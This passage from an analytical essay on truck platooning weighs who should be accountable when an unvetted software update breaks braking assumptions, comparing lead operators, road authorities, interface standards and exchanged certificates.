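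Compensation is easier to arrange. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and keeps manufacturers liable for updates they control. When several companies are liable for the same injury, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A court might blame the middle truck's maker for breaking its promise. The directive also takes into account how connected products can be expected to affect one another, so the court might blame the rear truck's maker for relying on a promise that its truck never checked. The injured driver has a good chance of being paid, but the sixth premise requires someone who could have stopped the trucks from setting off 11 metres apart.

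### Four ways to fill the gap

A lead operator, such as a haulier or a company that arranges platoons for others, could hold the approval for the whole platoon. It would write the safety case and decide which trucks and software versions may join. Drone operators and factory integrators already do something like this, as do railway companies when they make up a train and check its brakes. In the example, the operator would have excluded the middle truck until somebody had assessed the update. However, the operator would answer for brakes and software that it did not design and whose details rival makers keep secret. A company that earns money from each platoon also has a reason to accept doubtful trucks.

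An infrastructure authority could approve platoons on its own roads, much as a railway's control centre decides which train may proceed. Only the authority could see interactions between platoons, such as a hundred trucks crowding one radio channel. But road authorities lack the staff, equipment and data for this, and under the US strategy they are not expected to make special investments for automated vehicles in the foreseeable future. Platoons would also come under a new authority at each border, and an outage at one authority could stop every platoon in its area.

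With an approved interface standard, a regulator would make the contract between members a legal requirement and approve each maker's trucks against it. The standard would need a maximum braking rate as well as a minimum for a routine check to have caught the update. This approach is inexpensive to enforce, and makers can keep their designs secret. However, a standard has the same blind spot as any contract, and makers may interpret it differently, as ENSEMBLE's partners did. If every truck complies and the platoon still crashes, each maker can show that it did its duty, and nobody answers for the platoon as a whole.

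Finally, the trucks could exchange certificates such as ConSerts when they meet. The middle truck's certificate would name the software version it covers and lapse with any update, so the rear truck would have dropped back before the first kilometre. This arrangement acts faster than any of the others, but it fails if the maker wrongly decides that the update doesn't affect the certificate and renews it the same night. That mistake is plausible when the change looks like an improvement. A person or company must also still be accountable for the decision to trust the certificate.

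Only the lead operator satisfies the sixth premise, and the other arrangements would mostly make up for the operator's weaknesses. An interface standard would require makers to declare the few figures an operator needs without revealing their designs. Certificates would allow the operator's refusals to take effect within seconds, provided that someone other than the truck's maker has to renew them after an update. A road authority could license operators and revoke the licence of one that accepts too much.

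Even if no company takes on that role, regulators can require each truck to keep a distance that does not depend on private promises about brakes. One such distance is the 21 metres that the general braking limits require at 80 km/h while the radio link works. At that distance, the rear truck would have stopped about 4 metres short of the updated truck.
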